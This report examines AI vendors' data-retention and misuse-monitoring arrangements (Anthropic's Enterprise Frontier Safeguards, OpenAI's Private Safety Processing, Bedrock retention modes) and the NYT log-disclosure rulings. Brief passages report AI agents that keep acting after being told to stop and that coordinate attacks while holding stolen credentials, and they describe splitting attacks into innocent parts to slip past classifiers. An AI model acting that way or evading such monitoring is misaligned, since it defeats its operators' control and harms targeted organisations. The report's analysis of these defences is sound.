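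In a separate dispute, OpenAI and the plaintiffs disagreed over which logs it had to hand over. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes what followed. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted. In October OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. On 7 November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

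The judges held that even conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles were relevant, because they could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a licence. They considered users' privacy sufficiently protected because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited what the plaintiffs could do with it. OpenAI had cited a case about secret wiretaps, but Judge Stein answered that ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. He also found no rule requiring a court to choose the least intrusive method.

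OpenAI complied, under access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that were not directly relevant. As with Ms Weber's letters, removing the names reduces the risk to users but does not eliminate it.

Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the sample as consumer ChatGPT logs from December 2022 to November 2024. It contained no API traffic, and because the logs predate the preservation order, they came from OpenAI's ordinary storage. Businesses were exposed mainly through employees who had pasted company documents into personal accounts.

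In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million conversations in addition to the earlier 20 million. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as recently discovered. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that they date from before OpenAI installed a filter against repeating protected text. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes the order, which left the two sides to agree on how to de-identify the conversations. By its account, Judge Wang relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million users' conversations in another lawsuit, so OpenAI is not the only vendor affected.

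By October 2026, OpenAI was using the logs in its defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on fair use at the start of November.

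### Checking what applies

A retention period in a vendor's terms is a default, so the insurer has to check each feature it uses and each account it holds. Anthropic shows the applicable period in the account's privacy settings, and ZDR for one organisation does not extend to others under the same account. With OpenAI, an administrator can switch ZDR off for a single project while the rest of the organisation keeps it. Google provides a command that reports whether caching is on. In Microsoft's portal, a "ContentLogging" entry reads "false" when storage for abuse monitoring is off and does not appear when storage is on, so an administrator has to know to look for it.

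These checks confirm a setting, but they don't prove that the vendor has deleted anything or cover what happens in a lawsuit. Data Privacy and Security Insider advises companies to plan for lawsuits by specifying in the contract what the vendor keeps, for how long, and how it would de-identify the data and control its release if a court demanded it. The insurer should repeat the checks whenever its developers add a feature, because switching the claims tool from pasted text to uploaded files is enough to change the vendor's retention from none to indefinite.

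## Can vendors detect misuse without holding customers' data?

A vendor can look for misuse without storing its customers' text, but its software still has to read that text, and someone has to store it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each built a system in which the customer stores the text. If the insurer adopted one, any 30-day copy of Ms Weber's letters would be stored in the insurer's own cloud account, where the vendor's or cloud provider's automated checks could still read it.

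### How the dispute unfolded

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its first Covered Models, the new Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on every platform that offered them. In *Covered Models*, Anthropic reserves the label for models whose abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, go well beyond the previous generation's and make misuse more dangerous. Anthropic decides which models qualify. It added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Fable is on general sale, but only approved partners can use Mythos. In the first two generations, Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, but Fable had extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

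The rule affected ZDR customers, who had to switch retention on to use the new models, but not customers whose conversations Anthropic already stored. On Anthropic's own platform, the switch covers a whole workspace (a subdivision of the customer's account), and any workspace that can reach a Covered Model loses ZDR. An insurer that wanted Fable for its programmers and no retention for its claim letters would need two workspaces, or two Azure subscriptions on Microsoft Foundry.

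Many businesses declined to adopt the models. CX Today lists financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms among those that could not. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes reasoning tests for AI, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the secret test questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* in the newsletter The Batch. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its data-retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic still considered the rule essential for catching sophisticated attacks.

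OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to monitor customers across many requests while keeping zero data retention (ZDR). News of Anthropic's alternative leaked the next day, so Anthropic was probably working on it before OpenAI's preview. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks.

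OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective. Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

### What a single request does not reveal

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of a pattern that the one-at-a-time checks of ordinary ZDR miss. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that each conversation on its own looks like ordinary research. A security engineer might ask both questions in a normal week, so the combination doesn't prove misuse, but it does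 give a reviewer a reason to look more closely. A system that doesn't keep the first conversation can't detect the combination.

Stolen credentials raise a similar problem. If a thief uses the insurer's login, the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. A change in behaviour might give the thief away, such as a claims account that starts asking about network intrusion at three in the morning. To notice the change, a system needs some record of what the account normally does. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company saw in the preceding months involved stolen or misappropriated credentials of business customers.

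The third concern is AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI describes an agent that continues to act after its user has told it to stop. Each later step could look harmless if checked without that instruction. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger case from Anthropic's September threat report, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent passed attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

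These cases justify keeping some record, but not always the full text. If an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt, many should trip a classifier. Anthropic keeps classifier results even under ZDR, so a burst of flagged prompts on one account would look suspicious even if Anthropic had deleted the text. The case for keeping the text is stronger when an attacker splits the work into innocent-looking parts. Each part passes the classifier, so the stored results show nothing unusual, and a vendor could connect the parts only from the text.

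Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, agrees that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something, but says security teams have worked from derived indicators instead of raw content for a generation (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). He thinks the hard part is verifying an alert afterwards, because an investigator who has only a risk score cannot tell an attack from a penetration test the company commissioned.

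The choice of 30 days is also open to question. Anthropic says in its announcement that detection needs data for "a meaningful period of time", but it does not show why a week would be too short, or why a month is enough when an attacker could spread the work over two months.

### Why customers would not accept the June rule

In its account of talks with customers, Anthropic describes two main objections. The first was that another company would hold their data. Many businesses must tell their own customers which companies hold their information, amend contracts when that list changes, and audit each company on it. The insurer would have to do all this for a copy that doesn't help it settle claims.

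The second objection was to outside reviewers. Some companies hold legally privileged documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, which are subject to strict rules on who may see them, and have trained and cleared their own staff to handle them. Anthropic's limits on its reviewers reduce the number of outsiders who might read a file, but a law firm may not be allowed to let even one read it. A German health insurer would also have to consider the criminal law on customers' secrets. Anthropic offered eligible organisations customer-managed encryption keys and access transparency logs for its 30-day store, but Anthropic still held the data.

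Another risk of storing data, according to The Batch's article, is that an attacker can steal it or a court can demand it, as a court did in the New York Times case against OpenAI.

The GDPR allows a processor to store data for 30 days if the controller has a lawful basis and has instructed the processor to store it. CX Today's report that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is therefore too broad. The insurer's difficulty is only with the health details in some of its letters.

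### The two designs

The table compares the systems as OpenAI, Anthropic, Convective and Pogorelec describe them.

| | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Stage reached | Phased rollout since September | Public beta since late November |
| Text stored | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | Prompts and outputs, analysed over a rolling window |
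| Place of storage | Customer's Amazon S3 or Azure storage | Customer's Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage; Azure to follow |
| Encryption keys | OpenAI's, plus the customer's if it turns that option on | Customer's, as an option |
| What the automated system reads | The content of related exchanges | The content of related exchanges |
| Signal to the customer | Full alert | A "Safety Case" without prompts or outputs |
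| Signal to the vendor | Category and severity of the alert | None mentioned in the announcement |
| Who reviews a flag | Customer; OpenAI decides whether to act against the account | Customer |
| Who pays | Customer supplies the storage; OpenAI's announcement gives no price for monitoring | No charge from Anthropic; the cloud provider bills for storage, reads, writes and transfers |
| Where it works | OpenAI's API | Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock, Google Cloud; Microsoft Foundry to follow |

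The designs differ most in how much they store. According to Convective, OpenAI's system copies an exchange only if a safety classifier flags it or a sampling rule selects it. The system encrypts the prompt and response, writes them to the customer's storage with a 30-day expiry date, and keeps an index entry recording their location. Most of the insurer's requests might never be stored. But if an attacker's separate steps all look innocent, the classifier may flag none of them, and the system will connect them only if the sample includes enough of them.

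Anthropic's system checks a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of leaked credentials. The window makes the system more likely to connect the steps of such misuse, but it also means the insurer has a larger store of letters to protect. When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. The insurer's security team can collect the case from its storage or through an API, and can feed it into its existing software for managing security alerts.

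Accounts differ on how long EFS customers must keep the text. The Batch expects the same 30 days as before, but The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. The insurer should get the minimum period in writing, because it determines how soon the insurer may delete a letter.

Anthropic's label also covers storage in the customer's account, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. Under the September announcement, customers opt in to each separately. An insurer that arranged its own storage but did not opt in to automated review could not assume that it had ruled out human review. None of the three options changes the model's behaviour, its price or how many requests a customer may send.

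Which company runs the checks depends on how the customer buys the model. On Bedrock and on Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays within that provider's environment. The insurer uses Claude through Bedrock, so it would rely on AWS to run the monitoring properly.

OpenAI has a second version, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, which it used to call "Eyes Off". It keeps the content in logs on OpenAI's infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI's current terms describe these logs as encrypted and refer readers to a white paper for details. In August, OpenAI presented storage on its servers, with keys that the customer controls, as an option in development. Under the current terms, OpenAI can also require ZDR customers to use this version for particular models after giving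 written notice. An insurer that has promised its policyholders that the model vendor stores nothing would need to read that notice quickly, because the promise might no longer be true of the model it uses. OpenAI's staff may read flagged content under a separate arrangement called Safety Retention.

### What customer-managed keys protect

Customer-managed keys usually come in two layers. OpenAI describes this arrangement for its Enterprise Key Management service, which encrypts content that OpenAI stores for features such as saved conversations. OpenAI generates a data key, and a key service in the customer's own cloud account manages a master key. In systems of this kind, storing and reading a letter works as follows:

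1. The vendor's software encrypts the letter with the data key.
2. The customer's key service encrypts the data key with the master key. This is called wrapping.
3. The vendor stores the encrypted letter with the wrapped data key, and discards the unwrapped one.
4. When the software needs the letter, it sends the wrapped key to the customer's key service and asks for it to be unwrapped.
5. The key service checks whether the customer's rules allow this, logs the request, and returns the data key. The software can now decrypt the letter.

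The master key never leaves the key service. If the insurer revokes the vendor's permission, step 5 fails and the stored letters become unreadable, even though the vendor still has the files. A thief who copies the disk cannot read the letters, and neither can a vendor employee without permission to use the key. The log shows the insurer when each request to decrypt its data was made, but not what happened to the text afterwards.

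None of this hides the letter from a system the insurer has authorised. The monitoring software has to compare the words of different requests, so the key service must let it decrypt them. The model needs the decrypted text too. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, explains that encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but that a prompt sits in memory as plain text while a model processes it. Revoking the key would keep the monitor out, but it would also stop the monitoring the vendor requires.

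OpenAI says its personnel have no copy of the customer's keys. According to Convective, when a customer turns on its own keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a stored exchange. Both measures limit employees' access, but The Batch's article distinguishes "Our employees can’t see it" from "our systems can’t see it." The vendor's employees write and update those systems. A faulty update could copy decrypted text into an error log, and an intentional change could make the systems send more than a category and a severity.

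The insurer therefore has to trust the software as well as the keys. Special hardware can isolate a program and give the customer evidence of which version is running. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that such methods can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali also lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems.

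### Does "zero data retention" still fit?

The phrase is accurate about the vendor, but it misleadingly suggests that nobody keeps the data. Under ordinary ZDR, nobody keeps a copy for abuse monitoring once the model has answered. Under either new system, a copy can stay in the customer's cloud account for weeks, in a form that the monitoring software can read. As Convective puts it, "the retention moved into a bucket you own." Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep the text once it has reached the customer's storage, which implies that one of them holds it briefly before then.

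This is still an improvement for the insurer because it decides which of its employees can open the store, can see the access logs, and does not have to disclose the letters to another company's reviewers. In Anthropic's announcement, Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped design EFS, says that the bank keeps the logs in its own environment under its own keys, while Anthropic operates the detection.

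But the insurer also takes on duties it would not have under ordinary ZDR. It has to search the store when Ms Weber asks for her data, and protect it from theft. Convective says OpenAI's customers must not set their storage to delete the records before they expire, so the insurer cannot empty the store early. It would also have to include the monitoring copy in its risk assessment and retention schedule. And because the vendor still sets the rules for the monitoring, moving the files does not settle whether the vendor acts as a processor or a controller.

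In a lawsuit against the insurer, a court could order it to produce the logs. It is less clear whether a plaintiff could get them by suing the vendor, and The Batch's article found that neither company had addressed the question. US civil procedure allows demands for documents in an opponent's "possession, custody, or control". The vendor could argue that the files belong to its customer and are stored in the customer's account, but a plaintiff could reply that the vendor's software opens them every day. Customers with ordinary ZDR have a simpler defence, because there is no monitoring copy.

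### What happens when the system raises a flag

Under the June rule, an approved reviewer could open flagged text and decide whether it was misuse. Both new systems give much of that work to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security teams that they must now staff the alert queue. Since a Safety Case contains no prompts or outputs, somebody at the insurer has to open the stored text to find out what happened. That person may read Ms Weber's letters for a reason unrelated to her claim, so the insurer needs its own reviewer controls: a short list of approved staff, a reason for each access, and a log.

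The security team's workload depends on the rate of false alarms. Suppose the insurer sends a million requests a month and the system wrongly flags one in 10,000, producing 100 false alerts. If the system also caught one genuine case of stolen credentials, fewer than 1% of the alerts would be real, and a tired team might dismiss that one with the others. At one false flag per million requests, there would be one false alert for each genuine one. The insurer cannot tell which situation to expect, because Anthropic's announcement and OpenAI's preview give no rates for false alarms or missed attacks.

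A false alarm could also be hard to contest. If the insurer sells cover against cyberattacks, its claim files will describe how intruders entered a customer's network, and a summary of several such claims might resemble preparation for an attack. OpenAI would receive only a category and a severity, and could restrict the account on that basis. The insurer could appeal, but to show that the activity was legitimate, it might have to send OpenAI the confidential files that the arrangement was meant to protect.

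Anthropic's approach has the opposite weakness. Sending flags to the customer works well if the customer is the victim of a stolen password, a dishonest employee or an agent that exceeds its instructions, but badly if the customer is the attacker or has a security team that ignores alerts. Anthropic checks organisations' eligibility before admitting them, which should keep out most obvious wrongdoers, and its real-time checks can still act on a single dangerous request. But the case for retention in June rested on attacks that those real-time checks miss, and the September announcement does not explain how Anthropic would learn of such an attack if the customer chose not to report it.

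Gogia described the original disagreement, in August, as one over evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case material and the vendor to keep only the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has moved close to OpenAI's position. Gogia also cautioned that Private Safety Processing detects misuse but does not give the business a forensic record. A store of only referred and sampled exchanges would not let the insurer reconstruct everything an employee had done with Ms Weber's file.

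The Batch's complaint that technical details were scarce predates some of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and by late November its API documentation cited an appendix to one. The Batch also reported that neither company had published an independent audit of its design or its specific criteria for judging activity unsafe. An insurer considering either system should ask for the audit and the criteria, along with false-alarm rates measured on business traffic similar to its own.

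### What is available in the meantime

Anthropic lets eligible organisations use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ordinary ZDR for a limited period before they move to EFS. Anthropic says this is for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult for Anthropic to hold their data. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts organisations it considers eligible, and others can apply. The arrangement does not cover the Mythos models, and Anthropic may change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse.

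The option covers a customer's "own internal business applications". The insurer's claims tool, which only employees use, appears to fit, but a chatbot for policyholders might not. Companies that sell products built on Claude may pass the option on to their own eligible business customers if Anthropic agrees. The insurer reaches Claude through a data platform, so it would have to ask whether the platform has such an agreement.

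The concession is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument in August that retention was essential. While it lasts, Anthropic has no stored text to compare across these customers' requests, so attacks spread over several sessions, which the retention rule was meant to catch, are as hard to detect as before. Anthropic may consider the risk small among organisations it has vetted, or it may have decided that losing banks and hospitals as customers would cost too much.

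Access to EFS also requires an application, and Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that completing it does not guarantee a place. Until the insurer receives written confirmation of either arrangement, it should assume that a copy of any request to Fable will be kept outside its control for 30 days.

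## How do clouds and data platforms pass on the vendors' terms?

The insurer pays a data platform, not Anthropic, to use Claude in its claims tool. The platform sends the requests to AWS, which runs the model. Anthropic's rules therefore reach the insurer through other companies' contracts and software settings, which can change them.

### Bedrock's retention modes

Suppose first that the insurer's developers skip the data platform and call Bedrock from the insurer's own AWS account. They accept AWS's service terms and, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, may also have to accept the licence of the company that sells the model. A setting called the retention mode then limits what AWS may do with their prompts. AWS puts the four modes in order, from least to most permissive:

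| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| `none` | No storage by AWS and no sharing with the model vendor |
| `default` | Whatever storage by AWS the model's own policy provides for |
| `aws_review` | Storage by AWS, and reading by AWS staff |
| `provider_data_share` (legacy) | All of the above, and sharing with the model vendor, which AWS no longer does |

New accounts and projects, which are subdivisions of accounts, start with a fifth value, `inherit`, which means no choice has been made. To find the mode for a request, Bedrock checks the project, then the account, then the model's default, and uses the first value other than `inherit`. If that mode is below the minimum the model requires, Bedrock refuses the request. Otherwise, the request runs, and AWS keeps only what that model requires.

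Suppose the security team sets the account to `none` and leaves every project at `inherit`. A developer then sends one of Ms Weber's letters to Claude Fable 5 from a project that inherits `none`. Fable 5 accepts only `aws_review` or `provider_data_share`, so Bedrock returns an error and the model never processes the letter. An unconfigured account can't call Fable 5 either, because AWS requires an explicit choice of one of those two modes, so a developer can't start a 30-day copy just by picking a newer model.

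Suppose the team sets the account to `aws_review` so that its programmers can use Fable, and the claims tool in the same account calls Claude Opus 4.8. That model accepts all four modes, including `none`, so AWS keeps nothing from the request, although the insurer has allowed AWS to store it and have its staff read it.

The documentation was different in June, when AWS listed only `default` and `provider_data_share` for Opus 4.8 and described its data as "retained by AWS only". On the same page, AWS said it did not retain Opus 4.8's response when that model took over a request that Fable had declined. AWS has since added `none` to the list. An insurer that filed the June page with its risk assessment should replace it with the current version.

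Most OpenAI models on Bedrock fall between these two cases, because AWS keeps suspicious traffic to them. By the same logic, an account set to `none` should be unable to call them unless AWS has approved the account for zero data retention (ZDR). AWS approves one account for one model at a time, by adding `none` to the modes that the model accepts.

A project's setting overrides the account's, which a security team may not expect. If the account is set to `none` but somebody sets a single project to `aws_review`, Fable works in that project. To enforce `none` everywhere, the insurer needs a service control policy, an AWS rule that covers all of a company's accounts. AWS publishes one that stops anyone from choosing any mode except `none`, and a second that allows storage for abuse detection but not human review.

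Checking the setting also takes some care. It applies to one region at a time, and when AWS introduced it, customers could change it only by sending a command, not through AWS's web console. Bedrock also has two entry points for software, and only the newer one, called Mantle, has projects. The Japanese IT company Classmethod tested both in July, and its *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* warns that Mantle has its own retention setting, which a developer must check even if Fable already works through the older entry point. A team that monitors only one entry point's setting could miss a change to the other.

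### How Fable 5 broke Bedrock's promise

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* promises that inputs and outputs "are never shared with model providers". That promise let a company use a vendor's model even if it could not send data to that vendor. InfoQ credits the promise with getting Bedrock through procurement and legal review.

Fable 5 became available on Bedrock on 9 June 2026 with `provider_data_share` as its only permitted mode, so to use it, customers had to let AWS pass their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Near the end of its launch post, AWS warned that once a customer opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary."

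AWS changed its service terms on the same day. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that the earlier version already let AWS store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. The new version added that, by consenting, the customer instructed AWS to send the customer's content to Anthropic, which would process it under Anthropic's own data processing agreement.

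The companies gave conflicting accounts of where the data went. Another notice from AWS (2026), published the same day as the launch post, stated that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure". Anthropic also told customers that retained Bedrock data "stays in AWS". The security research firm Securosis suggested that the accounts could both be true if AWS stored the files and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read them there. It complained that neither company had given a clear written answer. Under the GDPR, the answer would not have changed Anthropic's position much, because reading stored data is also processing. The insurer would have had a new company processing its data wherever the files were stored.

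Chris Farris, who wrote the critique for Securosis, argued that neutrality was what customers had been buying. Without it, he wrote, Bedrock was Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". He also objected to how AWS introduced the change:

- AWS gave security teams no warning, and the new setting went live with the model.
- The launch post supplied ready-made commands for switching sharing on. AWS published the policy for blocking it later, in a subsection of the documentation that it did not announce.
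- One command covered a whole account, and anyone who held a suitable key could send it.
- A change made through Mantle appeared under a different log source from the rest of Bedrock, where existing monitoring tools might not look.

The immediate danger was limited, because customers shared no data unless they took action, and older models worked as before. The lasting damage was to the way companies approve services. While the promise covered every model, a compliance team could approve Bedrock once. After 9 June it had to review each model separately, and for Fable it had to clear Anthropic as a new subprocessor. InfoQ quotes a German practitioner on Reddit who called the requirement "a deal breaker". Another commenter, who had the contract with AWS that US law requires for health data, asked whether Anthropic would offer one too.

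AWS withdrew Fable 5 three days after the launch at the request of Anthropic, which cited a US export-control directive. The withdrawal did not undo the permission to share data that some customers had already given, so InfoQ advised them to block sharing again. Fable 5 was back on Mantle by 5 July, when Classmethod still had to choose `provider_data_share` to use it.

### Review by Amazon instead

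At the start of September, AWS began requiring the `aws_review` mode for Fable 5.1. In this mode, Amazon personnel replace Anthropic in any human review of the 30-day copy, and Anthropic receives nothing. According to ConductAtlas (2026), the service terms of 20 August still contained the clause on transfers to Anthropic, and AWS deleted it on 1 September. The mode now also applies to Fable 5 and 5.2.

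This is an improvement for the insurer, because AWS is already its subprocessor and no new company sees the letters. But AWS describes the extent of the review in two ways. Its retention guide allows staff to review any request to Fable, whereas its page on abuse detection limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. An insurer writing a risk assessment should assume the broader version until AWS confirms the narrower one.

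Accounts still set to the old mode, `provider_data_share`, can keep using Fable without changing anything, and AWS handles their data as if they had chosen `aws_review`. AWS says that sharing with vendors "is not supported today". If it resumed, these customers would already have given their permission, so they would do better to switch to `aws_review`.

AWS also treats the choice of mode as a legal instruction. It says a customer that sets `aws_review` is "explicitly instructing us to retain your inputs and outputs". If the data platform owns the AWS account, the platform gives that instruction, and the insurer may never learn of it.

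On Bedrock, the temporary ZDR option for customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards ends on 31 December 2026. After that, AWS plans to retain all of these customers' traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, and to let them use their own storage and encryption keys.

The same conditions apply to the model in AWS's other products. Since 1 September, the terms of Kiro, AWS's programming assistant, have mentioned retention and possible human review for certain models. A programmer could therefore accept 30 days' storage of the insurer's code by changing the model in a menu.

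### Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry and Google

Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, which is a different service from Claude on Bedrock. When the platform launched on 11 May 2026, AWS (2026) said that it processes customer data "outside the AWS security boundary" and is intended for customers without specific regional data residency requirements. AWS identifies the users, controls their access and handles billing.

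A customer of this service is bound by the AWS Service Terms and by Anthropic's commercial terms, data processing agreement and usage policy. AWS describes both companies as "independent data processors". According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic processes the prompts and outputs, while AWS processes billing and identity data. Retention follows the rules of Anthropic's own API, so a customer that wants ZDR has to ask Anthropic for it.

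The location of data processing and storage has changed since the launch. The terms that ConductAtlas (2026) recorded in May let Anthropic process content outside AWS, in locations of its choice. For workspaces created since 18 September, Anthropic runs the models and stores the data on AWS infrastructure. It may still use other infrastructure for older workspaces, and AWS's guide warns all customers that their data may not be stored in AWS. Anthropic operates the service even in new workspaces, so Bedrock's promise that the vendor never sees the data does not apply.

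Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* recommends Bedrock to companies that need their data processed exclusively within AWS's infrastructure. Companies can also buy Claude Enterprise, the chat product, through AWS Marketplace. A purchasing department therefore has to check whether a charge on an AWS bill is for the Claude Platform, Bedrock or Claude Enterprise.

Microsoft Foundry resembles Claude Platform on AWS. According to documentation cited in *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026), a customer's question on Microsoft's forum, Anthropic runs Claude and processes the prompts, while Microsoft manages identity and billing under its own data protection terms. Because Microsoft does not host Claude as its own service, an exemption from Microsoft's abuse monitoring does not stop Anthropic from retaining prompts. Google sells both a version of Claude that Anthropic runs and one that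 Google manages. With the Google-managed version, the 30-day copy of Fable's traffic stays in Google Cloud, according to Anthropic.

### Snowflake's two kinds of model

A data platform adds another company to the chain, so the insurer can see AWS's settings only if the platform shows them. Snowflake divides its models into two groups. The first is open models, such as those of Mistral, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama family, which Snowflake runs on graphics processors that it controls in a cloud provider's data centre. Snowflake manages all the software on those processors, and no customer's code runs there. If the model is in the same region as the account, the request never leaves that cloud provider.

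A request for a frontier model takes the same route through Snowflake's network but ends at a service hosted by a cloud provider, where the model vendor's code processes it. An insurer whose Snowflake account is on AWS can use Claude without involving another cloud provider, but using GPT or Gemini adds one. Requests to those two models cross the public internet, encrypted, after the machines at both ends have authenticated each other. The choice of model therefore also determines which companies process the data.

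Snowflake applies the same checks before either kind of model receives data: role, column masking, row filters, model allowlist and region rule, in that order. By default, every user in the account can call the AI functions and the allowlist admits every model, so the role check and the allowlist protect the insurer only after an administrator has tightened them. A masking rule that hides the "name" column still leaves Ms Weber's name in the text of her letter.

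One optional safeguard may also conflict with the region rule. Snowflake can scan for malicious instructions aimed at its coding assistant, but only if the account allows processing in any region, in AWS's US regions or in AWS's global pool. An insurer that allows only AWS's European regions could not use this scan.

### Three classes of data

Snowflake's access and training promises depend on how it classifies the data:

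| Class | What it contains | Access by Snowflake's staff | Use for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer Data | Tables, files and most AI outputs | Normally only with a reason, such as a support request from the customer | None |
| Usage Data | Metrics, query logs, and metadata such as table definitions | Staff involved in daily operations | Not for models that Snowflake offers to other parties |
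| AI Data | Inputs and outputs that are not Customer Data, such as a suggested database query | A limited group with a legitimate business reason | Not for models behind its AI features that it offers to other parties |

Ms Weber's letters and their summary are Customer Data and get the strongest protection. The handler's searches may get less. If the handler asks for all claims by a Weber that mention asthma, the assistant may suggest a database query containing both words, and Snowflake gives suggested queries as its example of AI Data. Once the handler runs the query, it may enter the query log, which is Usage Data that operations staff can access.

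Under the GDPR, a name next to an illness is personal data, whatever class Snowflake puts it in. The training promises for Usage Data and AI Data also cover only models that Snowflake offers to others. The insurer should ask whether query logs contain the full text of queries, and whether Snowflake trains any internal model on them.

### Does the data stay inside Snowflake?

When Fable 5 came out, Snowflake (2026) announced that the model was available "within the secure Snowflake perimeter". Snowflake used the same phrase for Fable 5.1 in September. A buyer could easily take the phrase to mean that the data never leaves Snowflake.

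That claim is roughly right for stored tables and open models in the same region, although Snowflake itself rents space from a cloud provider. It is wrong for Claude in the ordinary sense, because the prompt leaves Snowflake's machines for Bedrock. Snowflake's architecture guide makes the claim defensible by defining the trust boundary as "Snowflake's code plus the cloud service provider." Under that definition, Ms Weber's letters stay inside the boundary, and anything AWS does with them also counts as inside it.

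Neither announcement mentions retention, but Anthropic's retention rule applies to Fable on every platform. Unless Snowflake has an agreement with Anthropic to extend zero data retention to its customers, AWS would keep a copy of each letter sent to Fable for up to a month, and the insurer could not delete that copy using Snowflake's tools.

The sample code in both announcements switches off the check that a program normally makes to confirm which server it has reached, with a comment that this is for "internal endpoints". If the insurer's developers copied the code into a production system, an attacker who intercepted the connection could pose as Snowflake and read the prompts, so the developers should delete the line that switches off the check.

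### Databricks' two promises

Databricks makes its strictest promise for its assistive features, the built-in tools that write code and answer questions about a company's data. It says these features use zero data retention (ZDR) endpoints, so its model partners keep none of the data. But in June, *Claude Fable 5 is now available on Databricks*, by Bilal, Zhou and colleagues, announced that the company was accepting Anthropic's 30-day retention policy for trust and safety.

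The two statements are compatible because they concern different products. Databricks offers Fable through its AI Gateway, where customers choose the model for their own applications, but Databricks chooses the models for its assistive features. Its documentation names OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers of those models but does not list the models, so customers cannot use it to check whether any feature uses Fable. If one did, Databricks would need an exemption from Anthropic's rule to keep its promise.

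The current documentation goes further, stating that when customers use partner models through Databricks, "partner model providers do not store prompts or responses." Read literally, this includes Fable. It could be true for requests that go through Bedrock, where Anthropic now stores nothing and AWS keeps the copy. The statement covers only the model vendor, so the insurer also has to ask about the cloud provider. The June post does not say which company holds the 30-day copy, although Databricks was introducing Fable on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud.

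The label "Databricks-hosted" is also ambiguous. In the documentation for the assistive features, it refers to open models that Databricks selects and manages, and may use when an administrator turns off partner models. But Databricks' *June 2026* (2026) release notes also apply the label to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. An insurer that wants to avoid the big vendors therefore needs the model's name as well as the label.

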